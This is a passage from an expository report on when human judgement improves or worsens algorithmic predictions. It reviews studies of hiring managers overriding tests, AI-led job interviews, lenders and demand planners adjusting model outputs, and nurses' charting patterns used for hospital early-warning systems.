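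The main measure of success was how long workers stayed in the job. Among those who had left, the median stay was 99 days, although the firms spent up to several weeks training each one. Greens stayed 12 days longer than yellows on average, and yellows 18 days longer than reds. Because the firms introduced the test at different locations at different times, the researchers could separate its effect from general trends. Workers hired with the test stayed about 25 percent longer than those hired without it.

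The researchers then measured how often managers went against the test. They counted an exception each time a manager hired a yellow applicant over a green one, or a red applicant over a yellow or green one. Suppose ten greens and five yellows apply for four jobs, and the manager hires three greens and one yellow. The yellow was hired over seven greens, which makes seven exceptions. Hiring four yellows would have made 40, the maximum, so the exception rate is 7 out of 40, or 17.5 percent. Dividing by the maximum allows a fair comparison between managers with different applicants. The average rate was 22 percent.

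Among managers at the same location with similar mixes of applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. When managers' exception rate was one standard deviation (about 10 percentage points) higher, their hires stayed 6 percent less time. Locations with many exceptions also gained less from the test. Stays rose by about 26 percent at a location with an average exception rate, but by only about 9 percent at one whose rate was a standard deviation higher.

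### Separating insight from bias

Managers with useful private information should make exceptions, so they should be judged by how their hires turn out rather than by their exception rate alone. For example, three managers might each hire 100 people, when greens stay 120 days on average and yellows 108. The first hires only greens, who average 120 days. The second can tell which yellows are unusually committed and hires 30 of them, who stay 130 days, along with 70 greens. This raises the average to 123. The third also hires 70 greens, but picks 30 ordinary yellows because they share the manager's hobbies, which lowers the average to about 116.

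In the firms' records, managers who made more exceptions had hires who left sooner. If most exceptions came from insight, those hires would have stayed longer, so many exceptions must have come from bias or mistaken beliefs. Some managers may still have had real insight, since enough bad exceptions can outweigh the good ones. This is a good reason for the managers who overrule the test most to do so less, but it does not show that managers should never overrule it.

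The greens whom managers passed over might have been unusually weak. Hoffman and colleagues could partly check this because managers hired some of the passed-over applicants in a later month. Greens hired later stayed about 4 percent longer than the yellows chosen ahead of them, although this estimate is imprecise. The difference was clearer when managers had chosen a red first. Greens passed over for a red stayed 14 percent longer than the red did, and yellows stayed 12 percent longer. Applicants hired later may have been better than those who were never hired, so the check is not conclusive.

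The records also do not show job offers, so a manager who hires a yellow after every green has turned the job down appears to have made an exception. But the pattern was the same when the researchers considered only cases with at least as many greens as jobs, where it is less likely that all the greens turned the job down.

Managers might also care about things other than how long people stay, such as how fast they work, and so accept a faster worker who will probably leave early. For about a quarter of the workers, the researchers could measure output per hour, such as the number of calls a person handled. Managers who made more exceptions did not hire more productive people, and the estimate is precise enough to rule out all but a very small gain. These workers did one simple task alone, so other qualities, such as teamwork, could do little to justify the exceptions. In more complex jobs,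 a manager's impressions may be worth more.

### Candidates whom résumé screeners undervalued

A manager who overrules a test may be misreading the interview or the application. *Bias and Productivity in Humans and Algorithms* (Cowgill, 2020) removes the interview from the comparison. A large company had trained an algorithm on past résumés to predict which applicants for software engineering jobs would receive an offer. The company's human screeners could read all the information the algorithm used.

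Over about a year, the algorithm scored roughly 40,000 applications and picked about 800. A random half of the 800 automatically got an interview, while the screeners decided about the other half as usual. The interviewers did not know about the experiment. By comparing the two halves, Cowgill could measure the performance of candidates whom the algorithm chose but the screeners would have rejected.

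These candidates were 14 percent more likely to pass the interviews than candidates whom both the algorithm and the screeners favoured, and 18 percent more likely to accept an offer. Those who took the job also added and deleted 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations more lines of code per day. That is a crude measure of productivity, but the company did not reward people for it, so they had little reason to inflate it. The gains came mostly from unconventional candidates, such as people without an elite college degree, a referral or earlier work experience.

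The algorithm learned to value unconventional candidates even though it was trained on the decisions of screeners who undervalued them. Cowgill attributes this to the screeners' inconsistency. They usually rejected such candidates but sometimes let one through, and the records showed how those candidates did in interviews. This noise in their decisions reduced the selective labels problem. If the screeners had rejected every unconventional candidate, the algorithm would have had no successes to learn from. This useful variation may disappear if an algorithm makes all the decisions.

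Cowgill then told the screeners which candidates the algorithm had picked and asked them to rate those candidates from 1 to 5. The ratings predicted who would pass the interviews, but added nothing once the algorithm's score was known. This is evidence that the screeners neither had private information nor read the résumés better than the algorithm did, though only for candidates it already ranked highly. The ratings are little help in judging what a person could learn by meeting a candidate.

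### How an interview can make predictions worse

In 1979 a new law forced a medical school in Houston to admit 50 more applicants, whom it had rejected largely because of their interviews. By the end of training and a year of practice, these students had done about as well as the ones the school had originally chosen. Dana, Dawes and Peterson (2012), in *Belief in the Unstructured Interview*, cite this as one of several cases in which interviews failed to identify better candidates. They then tested whether an interview can do harm.

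In the main experiment, 76 students at Carnegie Mellon University each interviewed another student for 20 minutes and predicted that student's grade average for one semester. They also knew the student's earlier grade average, which the researchers told them was the best single predictor. Most then predicted a second student's grades without an interview. A correlation of 1 between predicted and actual grades would be perfect.

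| Basis of the prediction | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| Earlier grades alone | 0.65 |
| Participants without an interview | 0.61 |
| Participants after an interview | 0.31 |

People tend to rely less on useful information when they also have a lot of irrelevant information. Psychologists call this dilution. To see how much damage it can do, suppose an interviewer averages a student's earlier grades with an impression that varies just as much but is unrelated to any grades.

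| Weight on the impression | Correlation with actual grades |
|---|---|
| None | 0.65 |
| One quarter | 0.62 |
| One half | 0.46 |
| Two thirds | 0.29 |

Giving a little weight to an irrelevant impression barely reduces a prediction's accuracy, but giving it as much weight as earlier grades reduces accuracy a lot. The participants seem to have weighted the two roughly equally. After an interview, their predictions had a correlation of between 0.53 and 0.67 with earlier grades, depending on the type of interview. If everything else in those predictions was irrelevant, their correlation with the actual grades should have been about 0.34 to 0.44. The observed correlation was slightly lower, at 0.31, so the interviews do not seem to have contributed anything useful.

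In some interviews, the student secretly switched halfway through to answering yes or no by a rule based on the first letters of the last two words in each question. The interviewers did not notice, and they found these conversations at least as useful as the honest ones. Dana and colleagues call this sensemaking, meaning that people can build a coherent story out of almost any set of answers. This weakens the argument for holding interviews in case they reveal a broken leg (a decisive fact the algorithm lacks), because interviewers who can explain any answer will also see broken legs that are not there.

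The evidence for dilution is weaker than the evidence for sensemaking. The main experiment had only seven sets of grades to predict, from five students, so its result depends heavily on who those students were. In a second experiment, 64 participants watched recorded interviews with eight other students, and their predictions were about equally poor with the interview (0.28) and without it (0.26). When the researchers combined the two experiments, predictions were still significantly better without interviews. It is fairly safe to conclude that these interviews did not help, but less certain that they usually do harm.

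### When a machine asks the questions

These were unstructured interviews, in which the interviewer asks whatever seems interesting. Each conversation adds a few columns to the table at the start, but they differ from person to person, so most are blank for everyone else. In a structured interview, every applicant answers questions on the same topics, so an employer can compare the answers. Dana and colleagues note that structured interviews predict job performance somewhat better. But busy recruiters may not stick to the structure.

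Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, tested whether an AI system could hold the interviews instead. They worked with a recruitment firm in the Philippines that fills entry-level customer service jobs. Of 70,884 applications, 67,056 were eligible, and the researchers randomly assigned 40,103 to an AI interviewer, 13,557 to a human recruiter and the rest to a choice between the two. The AI interviewer spoke with applicants by phone, told them at once that it was an AI, and followed the same guide as the recruiters. Applicants then took a language and reasoning test. Human recruiters made every hiring decision, using the interview and the test.

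| Per 1,000 applicants | Human interviewer | AI interviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Received an offer | 87 | 97 |
| Started the job | 56 | 66 |
| Still in the job a month later | 46 | 54 |

Applicants interviewed by the AI were 12 percent more likely to get an offer than those interviewed by a recruiter, 18 percent more likely to start the job and 17 percent more likely to stay at least a month. All three differences are statistically significant. Most of the firm's recruiters had expected the AI's interviews to be worse than their own.

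In both groups, 82 percent of those who started work were still there a month later, so the figures do not show that the AI helped recruiters find people who would stay longer. The gain in retention came from the larger number who started. Still, the recruiters made more offers without hiring people who left sooner, so they had not simply become less selective at the firm's expense. In a revision of the paper, Jabarian and Henkel (2026) add that the productivity of the people hired did not decline either.

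### Where the gain came from

The interview guide contained up to 14 topics, and half of the AI's interviews covered at least ten of them, compared with a quarter of the recruiters' interviews. Jabarian and Henkel argue that when a firm spreads interviewing across many people, differences in how they interview add noise to what the firm learns about applicants. On this view, the AI had an advantage because it asked everyone about the same things while still following up on individual answers.

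Recruiters more often ended an interview early because the applicant did not meet a requirement for the job, such as living close enough, which also explains some of the difference in coverage. The number of topics covered no longer predicted offers once the researchers accounted for test scores and other facts about the applicant.

Recruiters also gave less weight to the interview score, and more to the language test, when the AI had held the interview. Among applicants who came to the firm's offices, a one standard deviation rise in the interview score increased the chance of an offer by about 9 percentage points after a recruiter's interview, but by only about 4 after the AI's. Recruiters who had not met the applicant may have been less affected by dilution. The experiment can't separate this effect from that of better questions, because using the AI changed both who asked the questions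 and whether the person deciding had taken part in the interview. A trial in which one recruiter holds the interview and another decides could separate them.

*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, points out that the results come from one firm and one type of job. Jabarian took an unpaid advisory post at the firm after the experiment.

### Later experiments

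Aka, Palikot and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Benefits of AI-Assisted Recruitment*, test more directly whether the extra information helps. For 1,108 applicants for technical jobs who had all completed an AI interview, they randomly varied whether recruiters saw the AI's report or only the résumé and a score based on it. A hiring manager who did not know which recruiters had seen the reports then interviewed everyone on the recruiters' shortlists. Of the candidates shortlisted with the report, 46 percent passed, compared with 29 percent of the others. The gap could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 34 percentage points, and two of the researchers have ties to the company that makes the AI interviewer.

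The report seems to have helped partly by checking what people claimed. In a second experiment by the same team, about 21 percent of those who completed the interview had listed a required skill on their résumé but showed no sign of it when the AI asked. The interview was also most informative about people with short careers, who have little on record for it to dilute. In the platform's past records, adding the AI's ratings raised the area under the curve for predicting who would pass the final interview from 0.62 to 0.79 for junior candidates, and from 0.78 to 0.86 for others. But the outcome in all these comparisons is success in another interview, and nobody yet knows how well these people did their jobs.

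Collecting better answers does not ensure that people will judge them well. In *A Brave New World of Hiring*, Avery, Ip and colleagues (2026) had professional recruiters and a commercial AI tool score the same recorded interviews with applicants for technology jobs. The AI's scores were at least twice as good at predicting applicants' employment and seniority a year later. The recruiters tended to let an applicant's first answer influence their scores for the rest, and their scores varied with the time of day. Both had the same recordings, so the recruiters' weaker predictions came from how they used the information. The AI's lead may be overstated because many large employers use the same tool, so it may partly have predicted their decisions.

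Interviews of this kind also change who applies. About 75 percent of the people Aka and colleagues invited to a 30-to-40-minute AI interview never completed it. Avery and colleagues found that asking applicants to record answers alone cut the share who continued by 53 percent, compared with 20 percent for a live online interview with a person. Recorded interviews put off many of the most qualified applicants, and women more than men. But in the Philippines, only 5 percent of applicants broke off because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 78 percent of those with a choice preferred it to a recruiter. Those who chose the AI had somewhat lower test scores. An employer that collects more kinds of information about each applicant may therefore end up choosing from a weaker group.

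## Lenders and demand planners who adjust a model's number

An employer may wait years to find out whether it hired the right person. A company that lets its customers pay later learns within a couple of months who pays late, and a company that forecasts its sales soon learns how much it sold. Staff who set credit terms or forecast sales often start with a model's figure and change it. Researchers can compare both figures with what happened and estimate how much the change helped or hurt.

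The selective labels problem is also milder here than in hiring, because a lender who cuts a customer's credit from $50,000 to $30,000 still sees whether the customer pays. But a lender who refuses credit altogether doesn't learn whether the customer would have paid, and a shop that orders too few coats and sells out doesn't learn how many more it could have sold.

### What does not fit on a form

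Economists use the term soft information for what a loan officer learns that does not fit on a form. *Information: Hard and Soft* (Liberti and Petersen, 2019) contrasts it with hard information, such as a payment record, which is easy to express in numbers and means the same thing whoever collected it. An officer's opinion that a shop owner is honest is soft information. The officer could rate the owner's honesty from 1 to 10, but a colleague might mean something different by the same score.

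Soft information is usually private, because a credit model has no column for it. But private information can also be hard, as when a supplier has just heard that a customer's warehouse burned down and the model has not yet received that fact.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied a Chinese company that lends to small businesses, where officers decide after seeing an AI model's recommendation. The officers' written comments recorded soft information, such as a firm's prospects, support from the owner's family and the story behind a lawsuit. Officers added more profit beyond the AI's recommendation when they used more of this information, and less when their own interests conflicted with the lender's. Loans with more soft information may also have differed in other ways, so randomised experiments are a better test of both findings.

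### Suppliers with a slider

In *Machine plus man*, Costello, Down and Mehta (2020) tested whether lenders make better decisions when they have more freedom to adjust a model. The lenders were 428 companies that supply goods to other businesses and let them pay later. Such suppliers often know their customers well because they deal with them frequently and may visit their premises. But they can have thousands of customers, so these companies subscribed to a credit-scoring service. Its neural network uses millions of transactions reported by subscribers, along with other data, to predict which customers will pay on time. The service then recommends a credit limit for each customer.

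At the end of November 2018, a random half of the lenders received a slider with the recommended limit at its centre. Their instructions were to move it up or down if they had private information about the customer. According to the working paper *Machine + Man* (2019), a confidential formula set how far the slider could move. Lenders might have taken a wide range as a sign that the model's recommendation was uncertain, but controlling for the range made little difference to the results.

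Lenders without a slider could also depart from the model, so the experiment compares more discretion with less, rather than people with a machine. Before the experiment, loans in both groups differed from the recommended limits by about 51 percent on average. But many employers restricted such departures, and lenders often needed a credit report to get a loan approved. The slider made departures easier by changing the figure in that report. The average gap then grew by about 18 percentage points more in the group with the slider.

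Lenders with the slider did not lend more in total. They made many small cuts and fewer, larger increases, and they moved credit towards customers with lower scores. To test these choices, Costello and colleagues held each customer's share of lending at its December level and followed the customers for two months. Late payments fell by 13 percent more for lenders with the slider than for those without it. The average score an outside credit agency gave the first group's customers, on a scale from 0 to 100, rose by 2 to 3 points more.

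### Which customers they judged better

The improvement came mostly from privately owned customers with no social media accounts. Extra discretion made no detectable difference for public companies, or for private ones on Facebook, LinkedIn or Twitter. The researchers suggest that much of the information that used to require a personal relationship is now available to models. But businesses without social media may also be smaller or less established, so the missing accounts may not be what made the difference.

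Lenders seem to have used private information. They were more likely to have written comments about the customers whose limits they changed most. One lender wrote that a customer had promised to pay eventually because the supplier had allowed 45 days for payment from the start. Different lenders also adjusted the same customer's limit by very different amounts, which the researchers take as evidence that the lenders were not all responding to the same public facts. Noise would also produce such disagreement, but it would not explain why late payments fell.

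Lenders made larger adjustments for new customers than for old ones, although one might expect them to know their old customers better. Some said they investigate new customers thoroughly. The model also has few past transactions between the two companies to learn from. The lender's advantage may therefore come from both the model's short dataset and the lender's wider one.

The results are harder to interpret for customers with many suppliers. In the working paper, lenders with the slider took on more risk with these customers and had more late payments, but their total orders rose by 68 percent more than those of the other lenders. A supplier may reasonably accept a late payment to win a sale, a payoff that a model predicting only late payment omits. But the order figures do not show which customers placed the orders, so the extra sales may have come from others. The published abstract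 describes the effects as stronger in competitive markets without mentioning this rise in risk.

Two months is also a short time to judge credit risk, and the researchers did not preregister their comparisons between groups of customers. Costello serves on the scoring company's advisory board. The experiment is still fairly good evidence that discretion can improve lending, but weaker evidence about which customers it helps with.

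### Underwriters who earn commission

*Rise of the Machines* (Jansen, Nguyen and Shams, 2025) describes an experiment with car loans in which an automated system did better than human underwriters, who decide whether to offer a loan and on what terms. An American lender had launched the system to replace them and, from 2013, assigned each application at random to the system or to a person. About 2 million applications led to 140,000 loans, mostly to people with poor credit.

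Loans that people approved earned a profit of 26.4 percent of the money invested, and loans that the machine approved earned 2.7 percentage points more. The machine's loans had interest rates about 0.44 points higher, but their default rate was 1.6 points lower than the 23.5 percent rate for loans that people approved. The profit figures include estimates for loans that borrowers were still repaying.

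Underwriters did about as well as the machine on simple, low-risk loans but much worse on riskier and more complex ones. Many defenders of human underwriting would expect the opposite, since soft information should be most useful when an applicant's credit file contains little. Jansen and colleagues offer two explanations: people struggle to weigh so many facts at once, and the underwriters' interests differed from the lender's.

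The conflict of interest arises because car dealers offer each loan to several lenders and choose among their bids. An early draft, *Human vs. Machine* (2020), explains that underwriters earned monthly commission, so they had a reason to win loans by offering overly generous terms. The lender also restricted high-risk borrowers' access to loans above 125 percent of the car's value. The loans that underwriters approved clustered just below that limit, and those loans had riskier borrowers and lower interest rates. Among loans just below the limit, the default rate after three years was about 8 percentage points lower for those the machine had approved.

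The draft also mentions that dealers sometimes gave human underwriters extra information that helped a buyer get credit. This information is private, but a dealer who wants to sell a car has little reason to pass on bad news. An underwriter who believed all of it could easily do worse than a machine without it.

The two experiments are compatible because the underwriters worked without the machine's figure, while the suppliers adjusted one. A person who predicts worse than a model may still be able to improve its prediction, as the earlier example with variances showed. The car-loan experiment had no group in which underwriters adjusted the machine's terms, so it does not show whether they could have improved them. If they had still earned commission for winning loans, they would have had the same reason to be too generous.

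### Adjustments a model can copy

Some adjustments that look like intuition are based mainly on recorded information. At a large American bank, a scorecard rated the risk of business borrowers from 1 to 15. Managers then reviewed the rating and often changed it, usually to a higher risk. Harding and Vasconcelos (2022), in *Managers Versus Machines*, trained algorithms on 37,449 of these reviews and reproduced the managers' final ratings with over 95 percent accuracy.

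The algorithms used everything in the bank's files that a manager might have seen, including assessments of how well each borrower was run. But financial figures mattered most, so any advantage the managers had over the scorecard could have come largely from columns that the bank already had and the scorecard did not use. The reviews covered only 4,414 borrowers, so the algorithms may also have benefited from repeated reviews of the same firms.

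This resembles the "predicted judge" in the New York bail study, but Harding and Vasconcelos did not test whether the managers' changes were right. Fewer than 1 percent of the loans defaulted, and banks often renegotiate a troubled loan before it defaults.

How a lender presents a recommendation may also affect how well loan officers use what they know. ASU News' *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026) describes a field experiment by Tian Lu in which officers made more accurate and fairer decisions when the lender encouraged them to question an AI's recommendations rather than accept them automatically.

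### Large and small changes to a sales forecast

Demand planners estimate how much of each product a company will sell, so that it can make or order the right amount. Software usually produces a first forecast from past sales. Planners then adjust it for things that may be missing from the software's data, such as a promotion next month.

In *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, Fildes and colleagues (2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four companies. Planners' adjustments improved accuracy on average at three of them. Larger adjustments tended to improve accuracy more, while small ones often made forecasts worse. Downward adjustments were much more likely to help than upward ones, which were also more often in the wrong direction.

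A planner who halves a forecast probably has a definite reason, such as the loss of a major customer, but one who raises a forecast from 1,000 to 1,030 may just feel that the figure looks low. Even when a small adjustment is right, it helps little, because a change of 30 units can reduce the error by at most 30 units. This fits Meehl's advice to depart from a formula only for something as clear as a broken leg.

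Fildes and colleagues think the poor results of upward adjustments reflect a bias towards optimism. Planners may also raise a forecast on purpose because they would rather have too much stock than run out. That may be sensible when deciding how much to order, but it makes the forecast less accurate.

### Overrides of products with a short history

In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha (2020) report an experiment at a retailer of replacement car parts. Its merchants, the staff who manage its products, could override a data-driven tool. Their overrides reduced profitability by 5.77 percent overall. They increased it for products whose sales were still growing, but reduced it for mature and declining products.

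Chen, Hu and Li (2022) point out in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* that growing products have little sales history. As with the suppliers' new customers, the merchants may have helped because the tool had too few rows, even if they knew nothing special about the product. For example, someone who knows that cars of a certain model are reaching the age when their brakes wear out could improve on a forecast based on a few months of brake sales. That advantage would shrink as sales records accumulate, whereas a merchant who knows about an unrecorded promotion would keep an advantage however long the records became.

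Chen, Hu and Li also built a mathematical model of someone who overrides an algorithm only when its figure seems too high. Suppose pricing software recommends charging $5.10 for a gallon of fuel, but the filling station's manager sees a nearby rival charging $4.80 and refuses to go above $5.00. If the algorithm keeps getting closer to the best price as it gets more data, and the manager's rule stays the same, the rule usually stops being useful.

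Because the rule does not depend on the algorithm, it can remain useful if the algorithm omits rivals' prices, models the effect of price on demand incorrectly or is trained on faulty data. A rival's price may be private information, but even a manager with no private information can use the rule to protect the station from a badly specified model or corrupted data. Child-protection workers in Allegheny County similarly caught some errors caused by the software fault.

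### Overriding about half the time

Managers may find it difficult to tell which figures need changing. FM magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* describes a study of managers who overrode about 48 percent of a model's recommendations on which products to stock. The reported percentages imply roughly this breakdown of all their decisions:

| | An override could have helped | The model was best left alone |
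|---|---|---|
| Managers overrode the model | 10% | 38% |
| Managers followed the model | 10% | 42% |

The managers overrode about half of the recommendations in each column. They caught many of the model's mistakes, but apparently only because they overrode it so often. The study, which covered one product category at one company, also found that managers' judgement seemed more valuable when they used information outside the historical data.

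### Averaging by habit

In *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*, Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2026) offer an explanation for why people with private information still adjust predictions badly. They argue that people tend to make their own prediction and then choose a number between it and the algorithm's. The weight people give each prediction stays roughly the same from case to case, whether or not they have information the algorithm lacks. The researchers call this naïve advice-weighting.

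Suppose a planner forecasts sales of ten products. The software is exactly right about nine of them. The planner forecasts separately from the same sales history and is off by 40 units each time, sometimes too high and sometimes too low. The software forecasts 200 units for the tenth product, but the planner knows that a promotion will add 100, bringing sales to 300. The planner mistakenly forecasts 160 from the sales history, adds 100 for the promotion and gets 260.

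| How the planner sets the final figure | Error on each ordinary product | Error on the promoted product | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the software's forecast | 0 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Uses the planner's own forecast | 40 | 40 | 1,600 |
| Averages the two equally | 20 | 70 | 850 |
| Gives the planner's forecast the best fixed weight, one third | 13 | 80 | 800 |
| Uses the planner's own forecast only for the promoted product | 0 | 40 | 160 |
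| Adds 100 to the software's forecast for the promoted product | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The equal average raises the forecast for the promoted product to only 230, because it gives too little weight to what the planner knows. It also makes the other nine forecasts worse, because the planner has no extra information about those products. A better fixed weight barely helps. The planner does far better by changing the software's figure only for the promotion. Even if the planner guessed that the promotion would add 70 units instead of 100, the average squared error would be only 90.

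A fixed weight suited the worked example at the start of the report because the person always had private information of similar importance. Here, all the private information concerns one product. Averaging the manager's and the model's forecasts equally, as Blattberg and Hoch advise, is therefore a reasonable default when nobody can tell which cases are special, but it wastes information when the manager can tell.

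A planner who starts from the software's figure also avoids bringing back their own poor reading of the sales history. Bringing it back is a different mistake from the double-counting in the model by Amin and colleagues, where a person treats shared evidence as new.

### Adjusting only for private information

Balakrishnan and colleagues tested their explanation in an online experiment in which participants predicted demand for 20 products and could see an algorithm's predictions. Participants did tend to give the algorithm a fixed weight, so they stayed too close to its predictions when their private information was valuable and strayed too far when it was not. This bias increased their prediction error by 20 to 61 percent.

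A second experiment tested feature transparency, which means showing people which facts the algorithm uses, even if not how it combines them. This helped participants judge when and how to depart from the algorithm, and reduced their error by 25 percent. In a third experiment, the researchers encouraged participants to stop averaging and to depart from the algorithm only because of their private information, which reduced error by 34 percent. The gains could be smaller at work, where planners have settled habits and may find it harder to tell which facts are private.

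An organisation can also ask for the adjustment directly. Chen, Hu and Li describe research by Ibrahim and colleagues on predicting how long operations will take. The research recommends asking people for an adjustment based on their private information, instead of a complete forecast, and feeding it into the algorithm.

People can make such an adjustment well only if they know what the algorithm has already taken into account. The suppliers in the slider experiment often could not know, because the credit-scoring model was proprietary. For example, a supplier who heard that a customer was paying other companies late might have lowered the customer's limit, although the model could already have used those companies' payment records to set that limit.

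## Putting human observations into the record: nurses' notes and AI transcripts

A planner who enters next month's promotion into the forecasting software puts private information on record. If people could record everything useful they noticed, the algorithm would have the wider dataset as well as the longer one, and there would be little reason to let anyone override it. Hospitals are a good place to see how far this can go, because nurses and doctors already write so much down.

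### How charting reveals a nurse's worry

Nurses often notice that a patient is getting worse before the vital signs change much. The patient may look paler or seem slightly confused. The nurse may comment on this in the electronic record, but colleagues rarely read those comments.

CONCERN (Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by RNs) is an early-warning system meant to detect nurses' worry from the record. Most early-warning scores give points for abnormal readings, such as a fast pulse. CONCERN mainly counts how often nurses enter readings and doesn't use the values.

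*Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* (Rossetti, Knaplund and colleagues, 2021) describes a model that adds up what nurses did for a patient over the past 12 hours, including vital signs measured, comments written, extra medicines given and scheduled medicines withheld. The model separates entries made at usual times from those made at unusual times, because a nurse who checks a patient at an odd hour probably has a reason. It also searches the nursing notes for 21 topics, such as chest pain or an abnormal mental state. The care team sees the result as green, yellow or red.

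Suppose a nurse keeps turning up a patient's oxygen to keep the blood-oxygen reading normal. A score based on that reading stays low. But nurses typically add a comment in this situation to alert the doctor, and Rossetti and colleagues found that the frequency of such comments was a strong predictor.

In the New York bail study, judges' departures from the usual decision were, on net, noise. CONCERN, by contrast, treats nurses' departures from routine charting as a sign that they have noticed something. In records from two academic medical centres, a red CONCERN score 48 hours ahead was about as informative as a high score six hours ahead on either of two widely used vital-sign scores.

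That 42-hour lead may partly reflect the staff's own actions. The events the model predicted included deaths, unplanned transfers to intensive care and calls for a rapid response team. A worried nurse may both chart more and call the team, so the model could predict the call without revealing anything about the patient.

In *Enhancing prediction of inpatient deterioration by combining clinical and nurse concern features*, Wan, Abdelrahman and colleagues (2026) largely avoided this problem by counting only deaths and cardiac arrests. They used records of 63,285 intensive-care admissions and made each prediction 12 hours ahead.

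| What the model used | Area under the curve | Deteriorating patients it flagged | Flags that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vital signs | 0.67 | 24% | 12% |
| How often staff made entries | 0.67 | 23% | 19% |
| Both | 0.71 | 28% | 26% |

The number of entries was about as useful as the readings themselves, and the two together were more useful than either alone. The comparison with vital signs alone is a little unfair, because that model used a standard points system while the researchers fitted the other two to the data. Hospital rules may also require more checks for sicker patients, so some of the signal may come from those rules instead of a nurse's worry. Even the combined model missed most of the patients who deteriorated.

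### The trial in 74 hospital units

A year-long trial tested whether CONCERN helps patients. Researchers randomly assigned 74 hospital units in two health systems to use it or to continue with usual care. The trial covered 60,893 hospital stays, about half of them in units with CONCERN, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *AI tool captures all-cause deteriorations, lowers risk of death by 35%*.

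In those units 0.55 percent of patients died in hospital, compared with 0.95 percent in the others, or one death avoided for every 250 patients according to NEJM Journal Watch. The researchers reported a 35.6 percent lower risk of death. The two death rates alone imply a reduction of about 42 percent, so the researchers probably adjusted for differences between the units' patients. Stays were 11.2 percent shorter, or more than half a day, and the risk of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, was 7.5 percent lower.

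Patients in the CONCERN units were also about 25 percent more likely to move to intensive care, as Columbia University Irving Medical Center's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* reports. The trial's 2021 protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, listed fewer unplanned transfers as one of its aims. The increase makes sense if doctors were moving patients early enough to help them, and the lower death rate supports that explanation.

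This is strong evidence that the system as a whole saved lives, although the effect is large for a warning score and worth testing in more hospitals. It is weaker evidence about the nurses' charting, because the units received a new display and training along with the new prediction, and no unit received the same display with a score based on vital signs. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings*, a review of trials on hospital wards, notes that the benefit of such systems may depend on every step from detection to treatment.

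The nurse usually knew already that the patient was at risk. Wan and colleagues note that nurses can find it hard to explain or justify a worry when the vital signs have not changed. CONCERN seems to have helped by passing that worry on to people who could act on it. This gave the doctors a new column of data, based on what only the nurse had known.

### What free text adds to tables

CONCERN mostly counts entries, but a language model can read their text. *Development and prospective implementation of a large language model based system* (Shashikumar, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2025) reports a test of this for sepsis in two San Diego emergency departments. The team's existing model used only tabular data, such as vital signs and laboratory results. In the new system, when that model's score fell in an uncertain range, a language model searched the patient's notes for signs of sepsis and of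 conditions that resemble it. Separate calculators then ranked the possible diagnoses. The system raised an alarm only if severe sepsis was among the top five and the notes suggested a bacterial infection.

| | Tables alone | Tables and notes |
|---|---|---|
| Past records: septic patients detected | 72.9% | 72.1% |
| Past records: alarms that were correct | 22.6% | 52.9% |
| Live test: septic patients detected | 70.8% | 70.8% |
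| Live test: alarms that were correct | 25.1% | 58.2% |

The new system detected about as many septic patients with roughly a quarter of the false alarms. But when the language model had the notes without the tables, it detected only 34 percent of septic patients, and 35 percent of its alarms were correct.

Some of the improvement probably came from what doctors already suspected. Shashikumar and colleagues looked separately at patients for whom a doctor had ordered blood cultures and antibiotics. In this group, 55 percent of the alarms based on tables alone were correct, about the same as the new system achieved for all patients. Knowing that a doctor suspected an infection therefore raised the share of correct alarms about as much as reading all the notes did, and an alarm that repeats a doctor's suspicion is of limited use to that doctor. But reading the notes raised the figure for this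 group to 80 percent, so the notes also contained information that helped to tell sepsis from other infections.

Other recent work also favours using notes, though it is less certain how much they add. *Structured Semantics from Unstructured Notes* (2025) found that information drawn from notes improved predictions and helped models work in hospitals outside the training data. In *Prediction of mortality and resource utilization in critical care* (2025), a model did better on a dataset missing about 15 percent of its free text than on one missing about 65 percent. The missing text is a plausible reason, but the datasets may differ in other ways.

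Free text also weakens Meehl's argument about broken legs, because a language model doesn't need a column for every rare event. If someone writes that the professor has broken a leg, the model can use its general knowledge to predict that the professor will stay home. Someone still has to notice the injury and write it down, and the model has to give the text the right weight. The image models that followed a false clinical history gave the text too much weight.

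### Recording the conversation itself

A note contains only what its writer thought worth including. A 2023 study described by Columbia University School of Nursing recorded 126 conversations between home-care nurses and 47 patients. The researchers added features of the conversations to a risk model that also used a standard assessment and the nurses' notes. This improved the model by 26 percent, according to McKnight's. But only eight of the patients later went to an emergency department or hospital, far too few to measure the gain reliably.

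The researchers told Home Health Care News (2023) that they first had to overcome resistance from nurses, who said they already documented everything. If that were true, the recordings should have added nothing, but the study is too small to show whether the nurses were right.

AI tools that listen to consultations and draft the notes are making recordings more common. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* studied one such tool at 14 emergency departments. Staff finished notes 3.4 hours earlier for patients they admitted and 6 hours earlier for those they sent home, and the notes contained less text copied from older ones. Earlier notes matter for prediction because a live warning system can only use what is in the record when it runs. Clinicians now also have to check and sign each draft.

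### When local knowledge reaches headquarters

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in 1945 that no central planner could run an economy well, because much of the knowledge needed is about "the particular circumstances of time and place". People on the spot have this knowledge but cannot pass it all on, so Hayek thought they should make the decisions that depend on it. In a column in the Khaleej Times, the economist Daron Acemoglu quotes Hayek's description of it as knowledge that "by its nature cannot enter into statistics".

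Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that AI is making this knowledge much easier to record and transfer, so control will move to the centre. Their model has a headquarters and several local managers, as in a chain of cafés. A manager who owns a café is in a stronger position if negotiations with headquarters fail, and so has more reason to put effort into the business.

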